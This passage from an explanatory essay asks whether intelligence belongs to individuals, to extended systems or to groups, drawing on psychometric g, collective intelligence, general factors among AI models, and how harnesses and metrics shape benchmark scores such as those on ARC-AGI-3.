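Clark and Chalmers consider a similar argument, that real thinking is whatever we can always bring with us. They grant it some merit but deny that it limits thinking to what happens inside the skull, since Otto brings his notebook everywhere. He might lose it, but Inga might get drunk, and neither possibility means that they lack their beliefs. They conclude that Otto himself is best regarded as a biological organism coupled with external resources. On this account, intelligence would still belong to an individual agent, though a slightly larger one. The agent could include the notebook because Otto carries it with him, but it could not include Manhattan.

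### Fixing a ship's position

Sometimes the ability really does belong to a larger system. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied how the crew of a US Navy ship worked out where it was. Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, gives a simplified account of the procedure, which the crew repeated every few minutes when the ship was close to land:

1. Two sailors look through telescopic sights, and each reads off the direction of one landmark.
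2. They report the directions by telephone to a third sailor, who writes them in a log.
3. A fourth sailor, the plotter, draws a line on the chart from each landmark along its direction. The ship is where the lines cross.

Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, treats a ship's navigation team and its instruments as one system that computes. Information about landmarks passes from the sights to the telephone, the log and the chart, and changes form at each stage. Each step is trivial for the person who does it. Hutchins argues that groups must have abilities that one couldn't predict from knowing their members. In computer simulations of groups, he found that more communication did not always help.

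This is a better example than Otto of an ability that isn't in any one person. A sailor at one of the sights knows only one direction, so as far as he can tell, the ship could be anywhere along a line. The team can carry on if another competent sailor takes over at the telephone, but not if someone removes the chart. The surroundings play the same role here as the wire and the socket do in the circuit.

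Blomberg points out that Hutchins goes further than Clark and Chalmers. They start with one person and add parts of the surroundings, while the ship's team has no central person. Hutchins says that the team as a whole can remember, notice errors and even show bias. Adams and Aizawa reply that he has found computation outside the head, but not cognition. This makes little difference to a definition of intelligence based on success, because the team succeeds at fixing the ship's position whether or not the process counts as cognition.

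But the example supports a claim about only some abilities. The plotter can still read charts after leaving the ship and can use that skill on another one. Hutchins's remark that people create their mental powers by creating the environments in which they use them fits the telephone and the log very well. It fits less well with the plotter's ability to learn a new procedure from a manual in an afternoon, though that also depends on someone having written the manual.

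In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas argues more broadly that intelligence is social from the start, because much of what an intelligent creature has to predict is the behaviour of other intelligent creatures, and because such creatures can combine into larger intelligent wholes. This may well explain how people became so intelligent, but it doesn't settle whether that intelligence now belongs to individuals or to the group. For example, people learn language only from others, but a hermit who has learned it can go on composing sentences alone for decades.

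### Doing without agents

All these writers except Hutchins begin with an agent and ask what to add to it. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, doubt that AI research should begin with agents. They distinguish "agential" systems, which produce and maintain themselves, from "agentic" ones, which only appear to pursue goals. In their account, only living things are currently agential, today's AI agents are agentic, and ordinary tools are neither.

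Part of their complaint is that nobody agrees on what an agent is. Some formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents. They also argue that words such as "belief" and "goal" add nothing to the mathematics of a language model, which multiplies large arrays of numbers. These words, they argue, also encourage engineers to build imitations of people. They would prefer to study the dynamics of whole systems, models of the world, and materials that compute through their physical properties.

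The point about mathematics doesn't undermine Dennett's reason for attributing goals to a chess computer, because a chess computer also does nothing but arithmetic. Giving up the word "agent" doesn't settle where intelligence is either, because someone who studies a whole system must still decide what is in it.

Their description of current practice does raise a difficulty, though. An AI agent usually consists of a language model with added tools, a memory and a procedure for planning. One could call the model the agent and the rest its context, or call the whole assembly the agent. Barack and Jaegle define an agent as a policy, together with whatever carries it out, and say that they are open to expanding this definition. They also don't mind the suggestion that an agent is what they call an agent-in-context. If so, their disagreement with an individual-agent account is partly about which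 things to call agents, and partly about whether anything useful remains when one takes away the surroundings.

### The toolmaker and the button pusher

Barack and Jaegle think that very little remains, and they infer that one can't compare intelligence across contexts. They give the example of two workers. Fred lived in the Stone Age and spent years learning to make the best hand axes of his time. George lives in the year 3000 and pushes buttons in an automated factory. George's products are far better than Fred's, and he would also beat Fred on any modern intelligence test after preparing half-heartedly with the help of a robot maid. But he would do badly on a test of the skills that Fred's world demanded.

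Barack and Jaegle argue that it assumes too much to say that Fred is more intelligent and would be running the factory if he had grown up in George's world. Fred did well partly because he came from the right family and could submit to a strict master for many years, and these advantages might not help him in the year 3000.

They are right that nobody could work out the answer from Fred's axes. But when George isn't paying attention, the factory keeps making parts, only a little less efficiently, whereas without Fred, his workshop would make no axes. So we can learn something about how much each man contributes, though not enough to rank them.

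Barack and Jaegle also say that Otto is more intelligent with the notebook than without it, judged by how often he arrives. So two different agents-in-context can be compared once someone has chosen a measure, though Barack and Jaegle note that the measure is then part of the context too. They rule out a ranking that needs no such choice. Their example is an agent that scores 1.0 on one test and 0 on another, beside an agent that scores 0.5 on both. Which one ranks higher depends on how the tests are weighted, as with the two chess programs. That is a real problem for a single scale, but it comes from having several tasks and would arise even if both agents took both tests in the same surroundings. It is therefore no reason to think that intelligence belongs to the surroundings as well as the agent.

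Not every change of circumstances can produce a new context, or Otto in the morning couldn't be compared with Otto in the evening. Barack and Jaegle explain this with the equation of a line, y = mx + b. Changing x moves us along the same line, while changing m or b gives a different line. Some changes in Otto's circumstances are like changes in x, and others are like changes in m or b and make a new agent-in-context. Barack and Jaegle decline to say which are which. Until someone does, it isn't clear how many comparisons their thesis rules out.

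### Could any machine be general?

Barack and Jaegle conclude that artificial general intelligence "in the strict sense" is impossible. They hold that performance across all environments is just one more specific task, which would mean there is no disposition to perform tasks in general.

They consider the objection that a system better than the smartest human at every task people now do would prove them wrong. They answer that such a system could exist only after many changes in technology and culture. People would then have the system as part of their surroundings, as George has his factory, and so could do much more than people can now. They therefore consider it uncharitable to compare the machine with people who don't have it.

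This reply could be made about any machine, however many tasks it performed and however well. The machine's arrival would have changed the context, and people with access to it would share in its abilities. So no performance could count against the claim, which follows from how Barack and Jaegle define their terms. That isn't a fault in itself, since no performance could refute a theorem either, but the claim gives no reason to expect machines to fail at anything.

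If "strictly general" means able to succeed at every task in every context, the conclusion is true and rather easy to reach, since no machine can even play chess without a source of energy. People usually mean something weaker, such as a single system that can do most of what people can do in the settings where people do it. Whether such a system is possible depends on facts about machines, and a machine's performance could be evidence for or against it.

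The complaint that the comparison is uncharitable isn't convincing either. Today's chess players live in a context that contains the chess engine Stockfish. A beginner who copies its moves plays as well as it does, so in one sense people-in-C′ have kept up. But the engine plays just as well without the beginner, who would lose without it, so it is fair to conclude that the engine is the better player.

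In late 2026, general-purpose models provide evidence for both sides. ARC-AGI-3 is a test set in unfamiliar environments. When it launched in March 2026, ARC Prize, which runs it, reported that people could solve all the environments while the leading AI models scored under 1 per cent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent in a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent, less than the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

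The same model gained almost thirty points from a change in its surroundings, enough to pass its rival's score in the standard setup. This strongly illustrates Barack and Jaegle's point. A report that gives a single score for the model without describing the setup is incomplete.

The rise since March is harder for them to explain. A new setup accounts for about thirty points of Astra's score, but Claude Fable rose from about 1 per cent to 79 without one, so most of that improvement must have come with the model. Models can also apply their abilities in settings very unlike a page of text. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid robot. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at ten tasks. When an ability extends this far beyond its original context,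 from writing prose to moving a robot's limbs, it is natural to credit the model with it.

Barack and Jaegle's practical advice still holds. To predict how a system will perform among people, they say, researchers should make the test as much like that setting as they can. A hospital choosing between two models would do well to try both on its own wards, with its own records and staff, even if one scores higher on every published test.

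## Do test results show one general ability, and does it belong to individuals or to groups?

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this among schoolchildren in 1904, and later researchers have found it with tests as different as defining words, completing patterns and repeating numbers backwards. People's scores also stay similar for decades and help to predict how well they do in school and at work. These findings are the best reasons to think that intelligence belongs to an individual, who carries it from one setting to another.

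### Scores over a lifetime

Psychologists express such links as correlations. A correlation of 1 means that one set of scores predicts another perfectly, and a correlation near 0 means that it hardly helps. Breit, Scherrer and colleagues (2024), in *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, combined 205 studies that tested the same people more than once. For 20-year-olds who took a test again after five years, the average correlation was 0.76. They also describe surveys of Scottish children who took an intelligence test at the age of 11 and again in old age. The correlation was 0.67 after 59 years and 0.54 after 79. By then the schoolroom, the teachers and most of the people around the child had gone, so something had evidently stayed with the person. (Infants are different. Their scores correlate at only about 0.2 with their scores six years later.)

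Marginal Revolution's *Intelligence predicts educational achievement pretty well* (2019) quotes a study of more than 70,000 English children. General ability at 11 correlated at 0.81 with overall results in national examinations at 16. It accounted for 58.6 per cent of the variation in mathematics results but only 18.1 per cent in art and design.

The evidence about work is weaker than psychologists used to think. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between ability tests and job performance at 0.51. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, retrace how that figure came about:

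1. The average correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28.
2. Ratings are unreliable, which hides part of any real relationship. Allowing for this raised the figure to 0.36.
3. Employees' scores may vary less than applicants' scores, because employers turn some applicants away, and this also hides part of the relationship. Hunter's correction for it added another 42 per cent, giving 0.51.

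Sackett and colleagues reject the last step. The employers in these studies hadn't used the test to choose their staff, so their hiring could have narrowed the range of scores that much only if the methods they did use correlated with the test at 0.80 or more, which is implausible. Sackett and colleagues' 2022 estimate of the correlation, which combines these studies with later and European ones, is 0.31. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which covers studies from this century, finds 0.22. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so test scores account for about 26 per cent of the variation in job performance on the old estimate, 10 per cent on the 2022 estimate and 5 per cent on the latest one.

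In *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, Cucina and Hayes (2023) reply that supervisors' ratings are a poor measure of how well people work. In a set of older studies, ability tests correlated at 0.27 with ratings but at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which workers carried out tasks from the job. Sackett and colleagues object that hands-on tests show how people work at their best, not on an ordinary day. Both sides may be right. A skilled mechanic who is often late could do well on a hands-on test but get poor ratings, so how well intelligence predicts good work depends partly on what counts as good work.

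### What factor analysis does

Suppose that a large number of people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Patterns | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **Arithmetic** | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Patterns** | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Memory** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Factor analysis accounts for the correlations in a table like this with fewer quantities, called factors, than there are tests. Here one factor is enough. Each test's correlation with the factor is called its loading. The loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for patterns and 0.5 for memory. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so for vocabulary and arithmetic it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

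The loadings can be calculated from the table. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and patterns, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64. This is the share of the variation in vocabulary scores that the factor accounts for, and its square root, 0.8, is vocabulary's loading. The average share over the four tests is 43.5 per cent, which is within the usual range for people of 40 to 50 per cent given in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023).

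Psychologists call this factor the general factor, or *g*. But in real data, similar tests, such as two tests of memory, correlate more strongly than *g* alone would predict. Breit and colleagues explain that current models therefore put several broad abilities, such as reasoning, knowledge and processing speed, below *g*.

### Different causes, same table

A factor summarizes how people differ, and it may or may not correspond to anything inside them. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor, but that would not make anyone less intelligent. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes psychometric *g*, the statistic, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes it. Spearman believed this capacity existed and thought of it as a kind of mental energy.

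The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations could arise without one. Imagine that the mind contains a hundred small, unrelated processes, and that a test score is the sum of those that the test happens to use. Vocabulary uses 64 of them and memory uses 25. If both selections are random, the two tests will share 16 processes on average. The correlation between the scores is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

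16 ÷ √(64 × 25) = 0.40

This matches the figure in the table. If arithmetic uses 49 processes and patterns uses 36, the other figures match too. Nothing in this imaginary mind is general, and a person with a high *g* has many processes that work well.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a more specific version in 2016. They think many different tests require attention and working memory, so a weakness in these lowers a person's scores on all of them, however good their more specialised skills are.

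Abilities might also have no process in common but help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary, for example, gets more out of an arithmetic lesson. In a model by Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006), the abilities eventually settle at levels that satisfy

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

where xᵢ is the final level of ability i, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much it gains from ability j. Take two abilities whose levels alone would be unrelated and equally variable. If each gains 0.2 from the other, their final levels correlate at 0.38. With four abilities, one can choose the gains so that they reproduce the whole table.

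Only evidence from outside the table can favour one of these explanations. If abilities help one another, for example, people who are ahead in vocabulary should later gain more in reasoning. In 2017, Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported this pattern in 785 people aged 14 to 25, and also reported that those ahead in reasoning later gained more in vocabulary. These results give some support to van der Maas's model, at least at those ages.

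Which explanation is correct matters less for the question of who has the intelligence. A person's hundred small processes are as much their own as a single general ability would be, and could last just as long. Someone can therefore believe that intelligence belongs to individuals without believing that it is one thing. But the model of mutual help does allow the surroundings a larger role. If a child reads well and a teacher responds by lending her harder books, part of the link between her abilities depends on the teacher.

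### A general factor for groups

Factor analysis works equally well on the scores of groups. Anita Woolley and colleagues tried this in two studies with 699 people, published in *Science* in 2010. In one study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. In the other, 152 groups of two to five people did a wider range of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. A general factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in one study and 44 per cent in the other.

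A group's general score correlated only weakly with its members' average individual intelligence score (0.15) and with the highest individual score in the group (0.19). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes, and worse if a few people did most of the talking.

Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson criticised this work in 2017. They reanalysed published data and found that the general factor accounted for little of the variation on many of the tasks. They also used simulations to show that groups who weren't trying could produce what looks like a general factor. The effect can be large. Suppose that 90 groups have completely unrelated scores on five tasks, while another ten make no effort and score two standard deviations lower on everything. Any two tasks will then correlate at about 0.26, and a single component will account for 41 per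 cent of the variation. (Even with no correlation at all, it would account for at least 20 per cent, because there are only five tasks.)

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also reached a very different result in 2017. In three studies with 312 people, members' own intelligence accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences between groups.

The largest analysis supports Woolley. In 2021, Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, combined 22 studies of 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, which predicted how groups did on further tasks. How members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. With this much data, it is hard to doubt that some groups do better than others across many tasks. Low effort could still be part of the reason, since a group that makes no effort on five tasks may make none on the sixth.

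Even if some groups do better because they collaborate well, the ability to collaborate could belong to individuals. Ben Weidmann and David Deming tested this in a 2021 study by randomly assigning the same people to several teams. Some people consistently made their teams do better than the members' individual skills predicted. They scored no higher than others on the usual intelligence tests, but they were better at reading emotions. So individuals may have a talent for teamwork that intelligence tests don't measure. A group can also have abilities that none of its members has, as the ship's crew that Hutchins studied did, so evidence of intelligence in groups isn't evidence against intelligence in individuals.

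### A general factor for AI models

Researchers have also found a general factor among AI models, and it is stronger than the human one. Ilić and Gignac found that it accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in test scores among 591 language models. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests were too alike and left out spatial ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten tests.

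Part of this correlation arises because newer AI models outperform older ones on most tests. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged 4 to 16 together, nearly all the scores would correlate, because older children do better at almost everything. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models on five tests. After he removed the trend over time, it still accounted for 77 per cent.

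Even models released at about the same time are not independent in the way that unrelated people are. Krakauer points out that their developers train them on overlapping internet text and improve them with known tests in mind. A model may do well on many different tests because its developers had more data, more computing power or better methods. These advantages would be a common cause of its high scores, but not necessarily a single ability inside the model.

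The number of factors also depends on how researchers look for them. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 versions of leading models on twelve tests, four of which imitate paid work. A standard rule for choosing the number of factors selected a single factor. But when Zhu held back each work test and predicted its scores from the other eleven tests, three factors did slightly better than a single average with the statistical methods that fitted best, though some other methods gave the opposite result. The single average accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in the work scores. Some of the rest may come from developers' specialities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions an analysis that found a second component, named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which were then often strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics.

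### One capacity or many

Believers in a single general capacity could cite Zhu's one factor, while believers in many could cite the better predictions from three factors. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, argue that the same evidence is read in both ways throughout AI research. They use "intelligence realism" for the view that intelligence is one universal capacity, which scientists can discover and use to rank different systems. "Intelligence pluralism" is the view that there are many capacities, each tied to a setting, and that ranking very different systems is impossible or meaningless.

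When larger models improve on many tests at once, realists see progress towards general intelligence, while pluralists see developers getting better at the tests they have chosen. When a model fails at long-term planning, realists expect more training or a better design to fix it, but pluralists take it as a sign that the model works quite differently from a person. Oldenburg and colleagues connect this disagreement with the older dispute over whether *g* is a real capacity or a useful statistic.

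They are right that people bring these assumptions to the data, but the two sides could still test some of their disagreements. If a model trained only on mathematics also gets better at law and at planning a journey, that favours a shared capacity, whereas improvement only at mathematics favours separate ones. Intermediate positions are also possible. Thomson's many processes are real, yet they produce a single ranking that predicts a good deal. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a further problem with pluralism in its strongest form. Like Bruiger's definition of intelligence as the ability to survive, it counts nearly every living species as intelligent.

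The philosopher Tim Crane rejects a single scale for a different reason. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, he argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational". He distinguishes thinking from thinking intelligently, and says that whether someone has thought intelligently depends on the context. Scientists can study people's mental capacities, but in Crane's view intelligence has no hidden nature for them to find. He concludes that no scale could rank people, animals and machines by intelligence, and that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

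An evaluative concept can still have a scale. "Good at chess" is evaluative, and chess ratings rank players very well. Crane's argument is stronger if the point is that chess has an agreed aim and intelligence doesn't, so different aims produce different scales of intelligence. Even then, the conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow, because a machine that did better than people at every task would score higher however the tasks were weighted.

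### What the tests leave out

In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test." In the surrounding passage, quoted in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (Brock, 2026), he calls this a narrow definition but the only starting point for a rigorous discussion of the tests. It was a sensible way to start because it let psychologists study the scores before they agreed on what the scores meant. It fails as a full definition because it gives no way to tell an intelligence test from any other test, such as a driving test.

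Krakauer cites a study in which researchers extracted *g* from different, independently constructed sets of tests and found that the results correlated above 0.95. So *g* hardly depends on which of these sets is used. But the people who made the tests had similar ideas about what a mental test should contain. They tested vocabulary and patterns, but probably not the ability to comfort a friend or to manage one's neighbours, which the Kpelle might have included. The correlations can't show whether those social abilities are part of intelligence.

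Test results also can't show how much of a person's everyday performance comes from their surroundings. Everyone takes an intelligence test in much the same conditions, usually in a quiet room without a phone or a colleague. Surroundings that are the same for everyone can't explain differences in scores, however much they matter elsewhere. The Scottish surveys show that an ability can last from one examination to another 79 years later, but not how well the same people would have done with a notebook or a good team. Krakauer makes a similar complaint about testing AI models without tools, which he compares to forbidding a literate person to write anything down.

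Finally, the correlations don't determine which scores are good. Suppose a marker scored the memory test in the table by counting mistakes. Its correlations with the other tests would become negative and its loading would change from 0.5 to −0.5, but the factor would still account for 43.5 per cent of the variation. If the marker counted mistakes on all four tests, the table wouldn't change, even though the highest scores would go to whoever got the most answers wrong. The same is true of AI models' test scores, so Zhu had to specify for every factor that a higher score meant a more capable model.

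## Is the measurer part of what is measured?

A marker can reverse a ranking by counting mistakes instead of correct answers, so a score depends on the marker as well as on the pupil and the setting. One could say that the score belongs to all three jointly and that intelligence does too, which would make the marker part of the intelligent system.

Barack and Jaegle give most of an argument that the measurer is part of what is measured. They hold that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, and count any measure of performance as part of the context. It seems to follow that intelligence belongs to the agent, the setting and the measure together. They avoid this conclusion by distinguishing changes that produce a new agent-in-context from changes that don't, but they allow that every change might produce one.

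Their own test for what belongs to an intelligent system counts against including the measurer. The test is to find the smallest system that can still do the task. Otto needs the street grid to reach the museum, but he would arrive just as often if no researcher counted his arrivals. The argument for including the measurer uses "context" in two senses, first for the surroundings that help an agent act and then for the circumstances in which someone judges what it does.

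### A horse that needed its examiner

Sometimes removing the measurer destroys the performance. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), which introduces an interview with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, mentions a horse from the early 1900s as a cautionary tale. The horse, Clever Hans, tapped out the answers to sums with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. Questioners had been unknowingly making tiny movements when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them, so his correct answers depended on the questioner as well as the horse.

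Pfungst discovered this by changing what the questioner knew and where the questioner stood, then checking whether the answers changed. A child who could add would have kept answering correctly under the same changes. Experiments can therefore settle case by case whether a measurer takes part in a performance, and the presence of a tester isn't enough to show that they do.

### Intelligence defined by an observer

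Frosini (2008), in *Does intelligence imply contradiction?*, calls intelligence "strictly dependent on the chosen observer". Frosini uses a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. An observer is a procedure that reports, at each step, the state of the thing it is looking for and the state of its surroundings. If it doesn't find the thing, it reports zero for the thing's state. The thing exists for as long as the observer keeps finding it, and its intelligence is the number of steps it lasts after the first. In one example, a small pattern called a glider travels across the grid and breaks up when it hits a block. The observer finds it at steps 0 to 14, so its intelligence is 14.

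"Lasting" can mean staying in any kind of game, so a chess player lasts by not losing. The choice of observer then matters a lot. An observer that works like a camera would see a pendulum swing indefinitely and have to rate it extremely intelligent. A human observer can imagine somebody stopping the pendulum, and in that world it doesn't last. Frosini accepts that an unusual observer will give an unusual verdict.

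Frosini also proves a theorem about observers with limited powers. Suppose a referee can distinguish four conditions of a fighting robot (including its absence) and five conditions of the arena, which makes 20 combinations. A robot that lasts more than 20 steps after the first must meet some combination twice. If the robot and the arena always responded the same way to the same combination, events would repeat forever and the robot would never die. So if such a robot eventually dies, and the arena is predictable in this sense, the robot must have reacted differently to two situations that looked the same to the referee. Frosini calls this behaviour contradictory and concludes that any sufficiently intelligent entity must be contradictory.

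A referee with sharper eyes might see a difference between the two situations, so the contradiction is relative to the observer. Intelligence is also relative to the observer in this model, but only because Frosini defined it as something the observer registers. Frosini says the strictly correct term is intelligence *detection*, and detection requires an observer.

Frosini argues that what exists, as well as what people detect, depends on observers. Frosini reasons that if entities didn't depend on an observer, no animal could hunt using camouflage. But camouflage seems to show the opposite, because a tiger in long grass catches a deer by being there when the deer hasn't seen it.

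Another of Frosini's reasons for including the measurer is that an intelligent entity may try to influence whoever is studying it. A job candidate does this by changing the subject after noticing that the interviewer is bored. But an interviewer who responds to the candidate is part of the candidate's environment in the ordinary sense, like an opponent in chess. The possibility of such influence is no reason to include a measurer who only reads the transcript afterwards.

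### The same model in two setups

Measurers of AI systems influence scores mainly by choosing the setup. In the ARC-AGI-3 tests, a program called a harness passes the state of a game to the model and returns the model's moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These were GPT-6 Astra's scores in September 2026, at four settings for how much reasoning it does:

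| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the standard harness, extra effort added 24 points, but with the adapter it made almost no difference. The measured gain from letting this model think longer therefore depends on the setup.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also used the adapter when it scored 100 per cent in November, compared with 70.3 per cent on the standard harness. It would be unfair to compare that 100 per cent with the 79 per cent that Mowshowitz reports for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, unless Claude Fable also had a harness adapted to it.

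Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness with the September result. That seems wrong, because a harness with no model attached would score nothing. According to ARC Prize, the adapter gives the model back its own earlier work rather than supplying solutions. A person who forgot everything between moves except a page of notes would also play badly, and if her memory came back, nobody would say the organisers had solved the game for her.

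### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) explain how an ability can stay the same while scores vary. They imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. In a badly lit room he may get them wrong, but he hasn't lost the ability. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and what someone does on a given occasion performance.

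They propose that a model has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". (They put the word in quotation marks because they assume that today's models aren't agents.) Requiring reliability excludes luck, such as when a program that can't do mathematics produces a correct proof by picking every word at random.

Success must also not be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer without adding. Similarly, Kevin might have memorised these particular vases, or be picking out the battered ones, which happen to be the forgeries. Harding and Sharadin therefore reject a simpler account, which they think most practitioners hold, that a model can do something if it reliably does it in *some* conditions.

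On this account, GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores don't conflict. The higher one is evidence of an ability, and the lower one shows that the standard harness interferes with that ability, as dim light does with Kevin's. The measurer controls the lighting, but the ability is still Kevin's. This explanation would fail if the adapter were doing the model's work, for example by storing solutions to the games.

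Harding and Sharadin do give measurers a role in deciding what counts as the model. A language model's core is a mathematical function that takes a list of text fragments and scores each fragment that could come next. They treat everything else as background conditions, including the prompt, the procedure for choosing words and any filters on the output. They regard this boundary as largely conventional and suggest that a feature counts as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed in every evaluation. By that standard, if all testers adopted the same adapter, it would become part of the model even though nobody had changed the model or the adapter.

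So measurers' habits can help determine *which* thing has the ability, but not what that thing can do. Similarly, surveyors can agree to count a porch as part of a house, which increases the house's recorded size but doesn't change how much rain the porch keeps off.

### Sudden and smooth progress

The scoring rule can also change how progress looks. Around 2022, researchers reported "emergent" abilities that smaller language models lacked and that appeared suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric.

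Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and a model's errors on different digits are independent. If the model gets each digit right 70 per cent of the time, it gets the whole answer right only about 3 per cent of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 90 per cent per digit, this rises to 35 per cent, and at 99 per cent, to 90 per cent. A measurer who accepts only perfect answers sees an ability emerge from almost nothing, while one who counts correct digits sees the average rise from 7 to 9 to 9.9.

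Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92 per cent of the reported jumps on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under just two metrics, one of which required an exact match. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing suitable metrics.

Both ways of scoring the ten-digit answers are valid. A bank needs the whole sum to be right, while someone studying how the model learns may care about the individual digits. In this example, both metrics rank any two models in the same order. The measurer's choice of metric changes the shape of the graph but not the model's answers.

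A score can also stop rising while models still differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines transcripts from tests that have become too easy to separate the best models. The transcripts still contained information about the models' capabilities, and comparing them in pairs was the best way to extract it. In some fields, the useful information was in the models' reasoning and tool use. If having a capability were the same as getting a score, the transcripts of two models with equal scores would contain no further information about it.

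### Do the instruments agree?

All measurement needs instruments and conventions. People chose to call the freezing point of water 0 degrees Celsius, and a cold thermometer slightly cools a small cup of tea. But we don't consider the thermometer part of the tea's temperature, because very different thermometers give the same reading.

Eighteenth-century mercury and alcohol thermometers gave different readings between the same two fixed points. In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, but air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he relied on air. If early physicists had taken such disagreements to mean that temperature depended on the thermometer, they would have had little reason to look for a better one.

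Psychologists use a similar test, which Harding and Sharadin recommend for AI. A good measure of an ability should give the same results as other measures of that ability and be distinct from measures of different ones. The measures also need to be independent, because two exams with questions taken from the same book will agree even if the book is bad.

Intelligence passes this test only in part. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Epoch also gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither model met that standard, and that GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65 per cent was 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2's. By contrast, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026),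 in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and finance.

Such differences have ordinary causes. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often cover only work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically for them. The models also have different strengths. In an earlier pair, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall on Epoch's index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

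This resembles asking which of two people is bigger when one is taller and the other heavier. The answer depends on who is asking and why, but their heights and weights don't. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra's strength in mathematics and relative weakness in software engineering can both be facts about the model, while the measurer decides how much each should count.

Measures agree much better when the differences are large. In Hernández-Orallo's experiment, the leader changed with the reference model, but the two weakest systems always came last. Thermometers agree on amounts as well as order, whereas nobody knows how to convert 17 points on Epoch's tasks into points on its index or into a difference in IQ. For now, the evidence for separate abilities that exist apart from any particular test, and for a rough overall ordering, is stronger than the evidence for a single quantity like temperature.

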